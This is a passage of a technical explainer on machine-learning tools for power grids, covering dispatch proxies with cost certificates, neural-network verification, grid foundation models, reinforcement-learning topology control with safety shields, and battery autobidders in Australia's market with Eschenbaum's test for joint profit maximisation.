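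This happens because the cheapest dispatch usually lies at some of the limits. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, around 60% of the conventional generators were at their minimum or maximum, so any error in one direction would break a limit. An overload of 0.17 MW would not damage a real line, and a designer could leave a margin by training the proxy with a limit of 79 MW, which would cost $90 an hour. But a margin based on the average error does not protect against the worst one. Klamkin and colleagues cite research in which proxies with average cost gaps below 1% had worst-case gaps above 100%.

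### Repair, certificate and fallback

In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) proposes building the repair into the proxy so that training accounts for the repair's effect. Klamkin and colleagues use this kind of repair for economic dispatch.

Suppose plant A can produce up to 150 MW and plant B up to 190 MW. A proxy predicts outputs of 90 MW for A and 50 MW for B, which is 10 MW short of demand. A has 60 MW of unused capacity and B has 140 MW, a total of 200 MW. The repair step raises each plant's output by the same share of its unused capacity, here 10/200, or 5%, so A goes to 93 MW and B to 57 MW. Output now equals demand, and both plants are within their limits.

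However, line A–C now carries 81 MW. The repair does not enforce line limits, so the software adds a large penalty for the overload to the cost of the dispatch. This penalty makes the dispatch likely to fail the next step.

That step is a certificate like the cost floor in the previous section, except that a second neural network guesses the shadow prices. Suppose the proxy returns 89 MW from A and 61 MW from B, at a cost of $4,830 an hour, and the second network guesses that the line's shadow price is $87. The true value is $90. Because no permitted dispatch puts more than 80 MW on the line, the guess still gives a valid floor:

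20 × A + 50 × B ≥ 78 × A + 79 × B − 87 × 80

A and B together produce 150 MW, so the right-hand side is at least 78 × 150 − 6,960, or $4,740. The proxy's dispatch costs $90 more than this floor, a gap of 1.9%. The software accepts the dispatch if the user has set a tolerance of 2%, but discards it and calls the solver if the tolerance is 1%. The dispatch is only $30 above the optimum, and the other $60 of the gap comes from the wrong guess. Poor guesses cause unnecessary calls to the solver, but they can't make the software accept a bad dispatch.

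Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on models of European grids, the largest with 9,241 connection points, 1,445 generators and 16,049 lines. They solved 240,000 cases, equivalent to simulating each hour of one day under 10,000 scenarios. The solver alone needed 711 seconds with the work spread perfectly over 24 processors. The combined method was about 925 times faster with a guaranteed gap of at most 1%, and about 1,100 times faster with 2%. At 0.5% it was only 64 to 82 times faster, depending on how they trained the learned models, because more cases went to the solver.

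These speed-ups apply to large batches. The solver's time works out at about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, so a control room that needs one dispatch every five minutes would gain almost nothing. The cases also differed only in demand and left out the N-1 limits that make real dispatch slower. For risk studies with thousands of scenarios, though, the certificate is a better basis for trust than an average error, because it applies to each case separately and anyone can recompute it.

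### Proving a bound for every input

A certificate comes with each answer, while formal verification is meant to prove in advance that a neural network's error will not exceed a certain limit for any input within a given range.

A network with a single neuron can solve the three-node example. When demand at C is d megawatts, the cheapest dispatch has plant A produce d − 2 × max(0, d − 120) megawatts and plant B supply the rest. The "max" term is a ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

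Suppose training ends with 1.98 instead of 2. Up to 120 MW of demand, the neuron is off and A alone serves C, so the line carries at most 80 MW. Above 120 MW, the neuron is on, and the flow rises by 1 MW for every additional 150 MW of demand, reaching 80.4 MW at a demand of 180 MW. These two cases cover every demand up to 180 MW, which proves that the overload never exceeds 0.4 MW in that range, even at demands nobody tested.

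The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each model in Klamkin and colleagues' tests had 1,024 hidden neurons. If those were ReLUs, they would have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ on/off combinations, a number with 309 digits. Verification software therefore treats each neuron as an on/off variable and uses a mixed-integer programme to search for the worst violation, much as the commitment software searches for the best schedule. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the hardest cases. Narrowing the range of demand helps, because more neurons then stay on or off throughout that range.

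The attempts so far involve grids much smaller than a national one. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tried to bound the worst cost gap of dispatch proxies on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 1,354 connection points, with a limit of six hours per proof. The French grid has about five times as many connection points as the largest of these. A run that reaches the time limit leaves a range for the worst case instead of an exact value, so not every attempt necessarily produced a completed proof. According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), exact methods typically work only for moderately sized neural networks and linear constraints.

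Interval bound propagation is faster but less precise. It takes the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose demand lies between 140 and 160 MW, two neurons both output the demand, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the method treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −20 to 20 MW. Its bounds are always valid but may be too wide to be useful. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the same technique to the dispatch problem itself, to bound the optimal result and identify cases with no feasible solution.

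Klamkin and colleagues object that a worst-case proof is too pessimistic a test for adoption, since a few unusual inputs can rule out a model that works well on nearly all others. With their certificate, only the bad cases go to the solver, so the model can still handle the rest. A proof is more useful when there is no solver to fall back on, but it holds only for the grid and range of inputs it covers.

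### Models trained on many grids

Each proxy described so far works on a single grid. A grid foundation model learns from many grids, and its developers hope it will work on others with little or no extra training. Some of these models solve power flow, which means calculating the voltages and line flows that result from given plant outputs. Others solve optimal power flow, which also requires choosing the outputs. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) describes a common training method. The software hides some values at each connection point, and the model fills them in and is penalized if the completed values violate the alternating-current equations. According to *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the first version of that project's model, GridFM, handles only power flow.

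GridSFM goes further and predicts plant outputs and voltages. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (*GridSFM*, 2026) trained it on 54 power networks with 500 to 4,000 connection points each. In the alternating-current problem, unlike the simpler DC one, the permitted solutions can form separate regions. The best solution may jump from one region to another as demand changes, whereas a neural network's output changes continuously. They therefore trained the model on a softened problem that connects these regions by letting the model break limits for a penalty.

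GridSFM's cost error was 2.45% on operating conditions held out from training. Bhan and colleagues also use its answers as starting points ("warm starts") for a conventional solver, which computes the final solution. This reduced the number of solver iterations by a factor of about 7.5 on a model of the Texas grid with 2,000 connection points. Before using GridSFM on two grids outside the training set, with 6,470 and 10,000 connection points, they adapted it with 100 solved cases, which took less than 80 minutes on one graphics processor.

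A model without such adaptation has to extrapolate, which is dangerous, as the single-neuron network shows. If demand never exceeded 119 MW in the training data, the rule "A supplies everything" would fit every case perfectly. At 150 MW, the same rule would put 100 MW on a line rated at 80 MW, and nothing in the output would indicate the overload.

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) looked for failures of this kind in GridSFM and two other public models, GENCO and LUMINA. Their baseline was the DC approximation, which is roughly what real dispatch software already uses.

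The first tests changed grids that the models had been trained on. The training data included at most the loss of lines, never an added one, and adding lines worsened the models' results more than removing them. After one heavily loaded line was added to the 2,000-point grid, GridSFM's settings pushed nearby generators far outside their limits for reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The violation rose from 23% to 482% of the permitted range, but the cost error stayed at 1.1%, so monitoring only the cost would not have revealed the failure.

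LUMINA failed because its inputs do not include the electrical properties of the lines, so its answer stayed the same when Jolotia and Pareek lengthened 12 lines in a 118-point grid. Its dispatch was five times more accurate than the DC approximation at the original length, but 1.8 times less accurate at six times that length. Checking LUMINA's answer against its own power-flow equations did not reveal the problem, because the mismatch was the same at every length.

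The learned models also had problems at high demand. Near the maximum load a grid can carry, voltages fall steeply, and models trained mostly on normal conditions underestimate the drop. At the limit of the 2,000-point grid, LUMINA's error was 16 times that of the DC approximation. GridSFM, whose training covered higher demand, stayed more accurate than the DC approximation up to the limit, but it also produced answers beyond the limit, where no valid dispatch exists. A conventional solver would have failed to converge there, so the operator would at least have known that something was wrong.

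On unfamiliar grids, similarity to the training data did not reliably predict a model's accuracy. LUMINA's dispatch error was 17 times that of the DC approximation on a grid whose size and other measured properties all fell within the model's training range. Without adaptation, GENCO was less accurate than the DC approximation on every grid. *GENCO* (2026) reports a better result, with power-balance errors about 2.5 times smaller than those of the DC approximation. The two results are compatible because the model in *GENCO* had trained on synthetic cases from the grid it was tested on, Hydro-Québec's in Canada. Jolotia and Pareek conclude that current foundation models need solved cases and computing time for each new grid, which removes much of their advantage over an ordinary proxy.

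The boldest claims about speed concern planning rather than dispatch. In July 2026, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US Department of Energy summit that grid foundation models could complete studies for connecting data centres in minutes instead of months or years, with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. The trade magazine POWER reported his speech but gave no test grid, error rate or baseline for the thousandfold figure. Several of the 278 projects the department announced at the summit concern grid operations. Nearly all the awards are for a first phase, meant to test whether an approach works and deserves more money.

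## Reinforcement-learning agents that reroute power

The software described so far chooses which plants run and how much they produce, on a fixed network. A system operator can also change the network by opening lines or rearranging the connections inside substations, which engineers call topology control. This can relieve an overloaded line without the operator paying any plant to change its output. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning agents to make these changes.

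### Redirecting power inside a substation

A substation joins lines, generators and customers through heavy metal conductors called busbars. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) explains that, in the model most researchers use, each substation has two busbars, and each line, generator or customer attaches to one of them. Power flows between elements on the same busbar but not between the two busbars, so moving an element from one to the other changes the routes power can take.

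Suppose plant 1 sends 100 MW into a substation and plant 2 sends 60 MW. Two outgoing lines run to the same city, a weaker one that can carry 70 MW and a stronger one that can carry 110 MW. With everything on one busbar, the lines share the power equally and carry 80 MW each, which overloads the weaker line. An operator can remove the overload by putting plant 2 and the weaker line on one busbar, and plant 1 and the stronger line on the other. The lines then carry 60 and 100 MW without changing either plant's output, but each plant depends on a single line.

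These four elements allow eight arrangements. Each of the other seven either leaves a line overloaded or cuts off a plant or the city. In general, N elements allow 2^(N−1) arrangements, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Eight elements allow 128, and ten substations with eight elements each allow about 10²¹ combinations. A computer testing a billion combinations per second would take about 37,000 years to try them all.

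The potential savings are large, since managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. German law gives switching priority over redispatch (paying plants to change their output). But people often still choose the switching actions by hand, according to Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026) in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*. Planners get about 45 minutes to choose them in Germany and aim for less than 30 in Belgium. NESO, Britain's system operator, notes in *Network Topology Optimisation* that manual methods become harder once a plan combines two or three actions.

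Operators also have good reasons to limit switching. A grid with all its connections closed is familiar and robust, and Westerbeck and colleagues write that every additional switching action adds risk and needs a justification.

### Training in a simulator

Most of these agents train in Grid2Op, a simulator built by RTE, the French system operator. RTE also created a series of competitions around it, Learning to Run a Power Network. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulator works.

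Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives an observation, which can include the loading of each line, the output of each generator, the demand at each point and the current busbar arrangement. It then chooses an action, but Grid2Op lets it rearrange only one substation at a time. The simulator moves demand and generation forward, recalculates the flows and returns a reward. If a line stays overloaded, the simulator disconnects it and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The episode ends when the grid can no longer meet demand, or after 8,064 steps (four weeks). The usual score is the number of steps survived.

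Much of the research uses a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Its starting arrangement is stable, so the grid runs for a few days even if the agent never acts, and a useful agent has to keep it running longer.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes the history of the competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2023. An agent that combined a neural network with tree search won in 2022, and one that combined a learned policy with hand-written rules won in 2023. Several programs with no reinforcement learning finished in the top three, so there was no steady move towards purer learning. Early entrants introduced the practices of acting only when a line gets close to its limit and simulating a few promising actions before choosing one. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still builds on both.

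### An agent that searches ahead

Zetto and colleagues studied the tree-search approach in detail. It borrows from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Their agent does nothing while every line is below 98% of its limit. When a line goes above that, the agent simulates an action, follows the grid to the next moment of stress, and tries another action there, building a tree of possible futures. It runs up to 250 simulations per decision.

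A formula decides which branch to explore next:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the average reward from the action so far, P is the neural network's prior estimate that the action is good, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and 100 visits in total, an action with 60 visits, an average reward of 0.9 and a prior of 0.5 scores 0.98. Another with 3 visits, an average reward of 0.8 and a prior of 0.2 scores 1.3, so the search tries the less-visited action next. When the search ends, the agent takes the action whose branch kept the grid running longest, and the network trains on that choice.

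All results below are for the 14-substation grid. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm that improves a neural policy in small steps.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Share of four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (learns the value of each action) | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing plant output | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 3,250 | 40.3% |
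| PPO, switching, with staged training | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-inspired, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-inspired, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

The last three rows average the best points of four training runs, which makes those results look somewhat better than they should. The search-based agent needed about 40 million training steps, or 380 years of grid operation at five minutes a step, compared with about 100,000 steps for the tuned PPO agent.

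The winning reward was the simplest one tested. It gave the agent 1 for each step in which the grid still worked and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action. With a reward that mixed several goals, the agent reached only 4,484 steps. But survival is a limited measure of good operation, because a grid with a line at 97% of its limit earns the same reward as one with ample room, even if the first grid fails the N-1 requirement.

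Even a version with no guidance from a learned policy or value function reached 7,220 steps. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the intelligence may lie more in the search and the physical rules than in the learning. If so, the agent would be easier to check than a neural network that answers directly, because a search produces a record. An operator could see which alternatives the agent tried and how long the grid lasted under each, and could rerun any of them.

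Fabrizio and colleagues divided the work among many small agents. Each of the 20 lines has its own agent, which sees mainly its surroundings, and a manager agent decides which of them acts. In ten test episodes, the system kept the grid running for 6,114 steps on average, compared with 647 when no action was taken. It chose an action in 0.19 seconds, while an existing expert program that tests remedies by simulation took 2.56 seconds. The agents had first learned by imitating that program, and without this stage the system lasted only 1,878 steps. Dividing the work makes the neural networks smaller, but it doesn't make decisions simpler to explain, since a person would have to understand both why the manager picked a particular line's agent and why that agent picked its action.

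### Do agents find actions that people miss?

Fabrizio and colleagues say the main advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can find cheap, underused actions that human dispatchers don't know about or aren't used to. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it involved no dispatchers and compared survival only with doing nothing.

There is evidence from real grids that computers find switching plans people would probably overlook, but it comes from software that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Westerbeck and colleagues, two of whom work at the grid company Elia Group, use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of plans and keeps the better ones. For one historical situation at a European system operator, the algorithm evaluated 768,064 plans in three minutes. No single switching action helped. The simplest successful plans split two substations, or split one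 and disconnected two lines. The best plans cut the total overload from 1,269 MW to 160 MW.

Such combinations are hard to find by hand because each action can look harmful alone. Donkiewicz and colleagues give the example of two overloaded parallel lines between two parts of a grid. Opening one line pushes its power onto the other and worsens the overload there, but opening both forces the power onto longer routes with spare capacity. A planner who tests one action at a time would reject the first step and never reach the second. In 28 of the 107 best two-switch plans they found on artificial grids, at least one of the switches raised costs when used alone.

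Their own program is an exact optimisation solver, which they tested on historical data from the German grid. In one case it split a substation into three parts instead of the usual two, which reduced the cost of redispatch by 20.4% in simulation. Seven of the program's plans passed a full alternating-current calculation. Staff from all four German system operators reviewed these plans and found them plausible at first assessment, but said some actions might not be worth the effort of coordinating them.

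Donkiewicz and colleagues did not compare the plans with what operators did on those days. They considered that comparison unfair because operators later had better forecasts and faced constraints that the model left out. The average saving of about 7% in redispatch volume is therefore relative to no switching, so it shows that switching is useful but doesn't show that the operators had missed anything.

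The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2016 study of the PJM network, cited in the survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). In that study, computed switching actions outperformed those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. It too used optimisation rather than a trained agent.

The tools nearest to daily use are also search programs. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software at the Dutch system operator TenneT that recommends switching actions for the same or next day. The survey reports that real control rooms use the software. Its optimisation method looks for several good but different plans, so that operators have a choice. Progress is slower elsewhere. NESO found the trials promising but still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

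The evidence on reinforcement-learning agents comes from simulation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes the 2022 competition winner and demonstrates how people might use it. The agent ranks several actions in less than a second, and the operator tests them in a separate flow calculation before deciding. This test could show whether an unfamiliar suggestion works. Finding out whether operators already knew it would require giving them the same situations without the agent's help.

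### Copying the policy into a decision tree

One way to make an agent checkable is to train a simpler model to imitate it, which is called policy distillation. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural policy with PPO on the 14-substation grid and recorded its choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They then used these records to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The tree has 100 possible endpoints, and reaching one takes at most 18 questions.

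They then ran each model on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Policy | Same action as the neural policy's first choice | Episodes completed | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | not reported | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural policy | – | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest (100 larger trees) | 63.3% | 59 | 4,728 |

The transparent tree outperformed the neural policy it was copied from. Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute this partly to the neural policy's incomplete training. It still chose somewhat at random, while the tree always gives the same answer to the same observation. A better-trained neural policy might have outperformed the tree. The tree was only slightly faster, taking about 3.0 milliseconds per step, including the simulation, compared with 3.1 for the neural policy.

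The tree is a readable replacement for the neural policy, but it explains that policy poorly. The two disagreed in more than a fifth of the test cases. The neural policy relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mostly on which element was attached to which busbar. An operator who used the tree to explain the neural policy's decisions could be wrong about both the action and the reason.

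If the decision tree itself chooses the actions, a person can follow its branches and predict exactly what it will do. In the recorded situations, a few checks on busbars led to the same rearrangement of one substation almost 90% of the time. But the rule doesn't show why that rearrangement relieves the overload, and it would produce the same action if the busbars were the same but the power flows were quite different. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may generalize poorly for this reason.

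Reading all 100 rules also doesn't show that they are safe. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit but still completed all three weeks, so the survival score did not reflect the overload. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree. A proof would have to cover fewer branches than one for a neural network, but it would still need to show how the grid responds to each action at every level of demand where a rule might apply.

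### Blocking unsafe actions

A runtime shield leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action before it takes effect. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing instead. This constraint check works the same way whether the policy is a neural network, a decision tree or a person.

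Malik tested the shield after a forced line failure on the 14-substation grid, in episodes of 200 steps. An unshielded policy survived 50 steps on average. With the shield, it survived 158, and the shield blocked about 24 actions per episode. A two-layer agent with the shield survived all 200 steps and almost never triggered it.

These numbers are weak evidence. Two hundred steps cover less than 17 hours. On a larger grid, an unshielded policy also survived every step, so that test could not show that shielding improves survival. Malik calls the extra computing time negligible but gives no measurement. The paper is visibly a draft, with instructions for inserting charts still in the text. Its main part lists reconnections and busbar changes among the agent's actions, but the appendix allows the agent only to disconnect a line or do nothing.

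The shield also did not keep the lines within their limits, and the shielded policy's peak loading averaged 114%. If a failure has already overloaded a line, doing nothing is unsafe too. A fixed limit may make things worse by rejecting partial remedies. For example, the shield rejects an action that would reduce a line's loading from 132% to 107%, which leaves the line at 132%.

A one-step check can also allow a series of actions that ends badly. Suppose three equal lines, each able to carry 100 MW, deliver 90 MW to a city. An agent disconnects one to relieve congestion elsewhere. The other two then carry 45 MW each, so the shield allows this. The agent disconnects another, and the last line carries 90 MW, which is still below 98% of its capacity. A single failure would now black out the city. If demand rises to 105 MW, the line is overloaded, although three lines would have carried only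 35 MW each. The agent could not reconnect any lines with the actions listed in Malik's appendix.

A stricter shield could also simulate the loss of each remaining line. It would approve the first opening, because either of the two remaining lines can carry the whole 90 MW if the other fails, and it would block the second. But it would check only today's demand. If demand later rises to 105 MW, the two remaining lines no longer meet the standard, even though the agent has done nothing since its approved action.

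A shield that checks only one step ahead may also make the opposite mistake and block a useful plan. Grid2Op lets an agent rearrange only one substation per step, so a plan that needs several changes to work may have to start with one that does harm by itself, which the shield may reject.

Looking further ahead solves both problems in principle, but the computing time grows quickly. Dmitruka and Freivalds' version of the grid has 219 actions, and their runs without any control took about 4 milliseconds per step. At that speed, simulating every action takes less than a second, every sequence of two about three minutes, and every sequence of three about 11 hours. Tree search saves time by exploring only some of the sequences, so it can miss a dangerous one.

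Every simulated check also depends on its model and inputs. Westerbeck and colleagues searched for plans with the simplified DC equations, then tested the promising ones with the full alternating-current equations. At one of the two system operators, only 16.9% of those plans passed. Some failed because the overload had not really improved, and others because the calculation found no solution, possibly a sign of voltage collapse. Even the plans that passed still needed tests for short circuits and dynamic stability, which Westerbeck and colleagues leave to the operators.

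Errors in measured or forecast demand have a similar effect. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same controllers with more and less accurate estimates of demand, in a simplified simulator without busbar switching. With a fixed control rule, better estimates kept the grid running longer and reduced overloads. A shield has the same weakness. If it approves an action based on a predicted flow of 97 MW on a line with a 100 MW limit, and the actual flow is 5% higher, the line will be overloaded.

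## Automated bidding by batteries and the risk of collusion

The programs that clear a power market or reroute its power take the owners' offers as given. For large batteries, bidding software called an autobidder often generates those offers, using settings the owner has chosen. If several competing owners use the same company's autobidder, they may compete less, even without any agreement between them.

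The most detailed evidence comes from Australia's National Electricity Market, where anyone can look up every battery's bids. Batteries there set the price in about 1% of five-minute intervals in 2020 and about 22% in 2025, according to *No country for old peakers* (2026), a consultant's opinion piece in pv magazine Australia. In Queensland's evening peak, their share reached about 55%, while the share of gas plants fell from 23% to 5% in six years.

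### What stored energy is worth

A gas plant burns fuel for every megawatt-hour it sells, so its owner can work out most of the cost from the fuel bill. A battery's owner has already paid for the stored energy, so the main cost of selling it now is the revenue it could earn later, when the price may be higher.

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, estimated this cost for Australian batteries with a Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions that limit later decisions. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

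Vₜ(S, x) = max over S′ of { π(S, S′, x) + E[Vₜ₊₁(S′, x′)] }

Here V is the value of having S megawatt-hours in the battery at time t, and S′ is the energy left after the current interval. The market state x covers the time of day, the price, demand and how full the region's batteries are. The profit π is what the battery earns in this interval minus the cost of wear, and E is the average over the market states x′ that may come next. A program solves the equation backwards from the last interval of the day.

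Suppose a battery can sell one megawatt-hour per hour. It is now 6 p.m. and the price is $180. At 7 p.m. the price will be $90 or $250, and at 8 p.m. it will be $100 or $200 with equal probability. Energy left after 8 p.m. is worth nothing.

If the battery holds one megawatt-hour, keeping it until 8 p.m. is worth $150 on average. At 7 p.m. the battery should therefore sell if the price is $250 but wait if it is $90. Following this rule earns $200 on average, which is more than the $180 it would get at 6 p.m., so it should not sell then.

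If the battery holds two megawatt-hours, it can sell only one in each of the two later hours, for $170 and $150 on average. Keeping both is worth $320, only $120 more than keeping one, so the battery should sell one now for $180. The right decision therefore depends on how much energy the battery holds, even when the price and the forecast are the same.

The lowest price at which a battery should sell also includes losses and wear. If one more stored megawatt-hour is worth $90, a tenth of it is lost on the way out and wear costs $5, the battery needs at least 90/0.9 + 5, or $105. In Eschenbaum's estimates, this threshold had a median of 151 Australian dollars in the afternoon and evening when both the battery and the others in its region held little energy. It was $38 when all of them were well charged, and $1 when they were well charged in the middle of the day. (All amounts for this market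 are in Australian dollars.)

A battery that holds back energy at a high price may therefore be doing what its owner would want, though the decision may look foolish afterwards. On 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia hit the market's cap of $20,300 per megawatt-hour, and some batteries did much better than others. In *'Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time'*, Heynes (2026) reports that Karimi of OptiGrid attributes the differences to how much energy each battery held and how good its algorithm was. OptiGrid sells bidding software, so it has an interest in crediting the algorithm. But a battery that had sold its energy earlier, based on a sensible forecast, would also have missed the peak.

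### From a forecast to ten price bands

An autobidder uses measurements from the battery, market data and the owner's settings. These settings can include how far the battery may charge or discharge, warranty limits, the owner's contracts and how much risk the owner accepts. The software forecasts prices, estimates the value of stored energy, and plans when to charge and discharge and how much capacity to reserve for frequency services. These services earn the owner money for keeping the battery ready to correct the grid's frequency.

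It then has to fit this plan into the market's bidding format. A trading day has 288 five-minute intervals, and each battery can offer energy at up to ten prices, called bands. The bidder must choose these prices by 12:30 p.m. on the day before and can't change them afterwards. But it can rebid, which means moving megawatts from one band to another, until shortly before dispatch.

In a hypothetical example, the software for a 200 MW battery values stored energy at $180 per megawatt-hour at 5:40 p.m. It offers 150 MW in the next price band above that value and the other 50 MW in the top band, where it will almost certainly stay unsold. At 5:48 p.m. a new forecast lowers the value to $150, so the software moves the 150 MW down one band.

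| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −$1,000 | $0 | $40 | $80 | $120 | $160 | $220 | $400 | $2,000 | $20,300 |
| MW at 5:40 p.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| MW at 5:48 p.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the price at 5:50 p.m. is $170, the battery sells 150 MW. Without the rebid it would have sold nothing. Because of the bands, any value of stored energy between $160 and $220 would have led to the same offer at 5:40 p.m., so the exact value can't be worked out from the offer.

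### Overrides and rebid reasons

The company registered in the market remains responsible for its bids, but it has little opportunity to change them. With ten bands for charging and ten for discharging, one battery's energy bids for a day can contain 5,760 quantities, and frequency services add more. In Eschenbaum's sample, half of the final rebids arrived less than 7.6 minutes before dispatch. He infers from the complexity and speed of bidding that owners rarely override their software, but he did not count overrides.

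Every rebid must include a brief, specific and verifiable reason and the time of the event that caused the rebid. For the invented battery, the reason might be that at 5:46 p.m. the forecast price for 6:30 p.m. fell from $210 to $160.

An investigator can check whether that forecast existed, whether it changed at that time and whether the rebid came afterwards. This can expose an invented or outdated reason. But the investigator can't tell from the reason why the software moved 150 MW instead of 50, or whose profit it was maximising. Two programs could give the same true reason for different rebids, even if one served only its owner and the other also protected the owner's competitors. And if the software keeps prices up by leaving megawatts in a high price band, it makes no rebid and doesn't have to give a reason.

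### Why bids from one provider move together

When competing batteries bid alike and prices are high, at least three explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What the software does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared forecasts | It gives many owners the same view of the evening but maximises each owner's profit separately | Bids move together, but no owner passes up a profitable sale |
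| Joint profit maximisation | It counts the profits of competitors who use the same provider | Owners pass up profitable sales that would hurt those competitors |
| Independent learning | Separate programs learn by trial and error that undercutting does not pay | Rivals retaliate when someone forces one program to undercut |

Eschenbaum tested the first two explanations with bids from April 2025 to February 2026. He linked 42 of 52 batteries to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of the 42 batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10. Together they controlled about two thirds of the 42 batteries' total capacity.

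A reform in July 2025 allowed a before-and-after comparison. Since then, the market operator has published how much energy each region's batteries held in the last five-minute interval, and how much each battery held on the previous day. Bidding software therefore has a clearer signal of when stored energy is scarce. The table shows how closely pairs of batteries moved together within a day, where 1 means exactly together and 0 means no relation.

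| Pair of batteries | Bid levels before | Bid levels after | Rebid timing before | Rebid timing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

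The timing of rebids is the clearest sign of shared software. Batteries with different providers rebid at almost unrelated times, even in the same region. The evidence on bid levels is weaker. The gap between the first two rows widened after the reform because bids from batteries in different regions moved together less, while bids in the first row barely changed.

None of this requires collusion, because software that serves each owner separately would react to the same forecast in the same way. It can still cost consumers money. If ten providers make separate forecasts, their errors partly cancel out, but if a single provider overestimates scarcity, all its clients' offers rise at once. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, concentrating batteries with fewer providers leaves the average price unchanged but makes prices follow scarcity more closely. For example, if customers use 5,000 MW in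 a quiet hour at $80 per MWh and 7,000 MW in a busy hour at $120, they pay $1.24 million. If the prices are $60 and $140 instead, the average is still $100, but they pay $1.28 million.

### Whose profit does the software count?

To distinguish joint profit maximisation from shared forecasts, Eschenbaum looked for sales that owners should have wanted but their software didn't make. He took evening intervals in which a battery was offering megawatts just above the market price. He then moved 10%, 25% or 50% of those megawatts down to the price band at which the market cleared, and recalculated prices and dispatch with nempy, an open-source copy of the market's clearing program. With the original bids, nempy's price was within $1 of the published price in 72.5% of intervals and within $20 in 97.2%.

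For each change, he calculated how much the owner would have gained, including the effect on the value of the energy left in the battery. He also calculated how much competitors with the same provider would have lost from the lower price. The test covered 49,481 changes for 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries.

Suppose one more megawatt would earn its owner $40 an hour after subtracting the value of the stored energy. It would also lower the market price by $0.50, and competitors with the same provider are selling 100 MW, so they would lose $50. Software that serves only the owner should make the sale. Holding back makes sense only if the software gives the competitors' profit a weight λ large enough to cancel the gain:

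λ ≥ 40 / (0.50 × 100) = 0.8

A weight of 0 means the software ignores these competitors, and a weight of 1 means it values their profit as highly as the owner's. If they were selling 200 MW, a weight of 0.4 would be enough to explain why the battery held back. If they were selling only 50 MW, they would lose $25, and even a weight of 1 could not explain it. Maximising joint profit therefore has more influence where one provider controls more of the capacity.

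No single weight explains every unsold megawatt, so Eschenbaum looked for the weight that leaves the least unexplained. For each change, he added the owner's gain to the weighted effect on competitors, counting negative totals as zero. He then averaged the squares of these totals. Suppose there are only two cases, the one above and one in which a sale would have earned the owner $100 and cost the competitors $1. With a weight of 0, the average is (40² + 100²)/2, or 5,800. With a weight of 1, the first case is fully explained and the average falls to 99²/2, or about 4,900. The best weight is 1, but it lowers the average by only 15.5%.

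His actual results look much like this. The first column shows the provider's share of near-margin capacity, his term for battery capacity within one price band of the market price.

| Provider's share | Tesla: weight | Tesla: better fit | Fluence: weight | Fluence: better fit |
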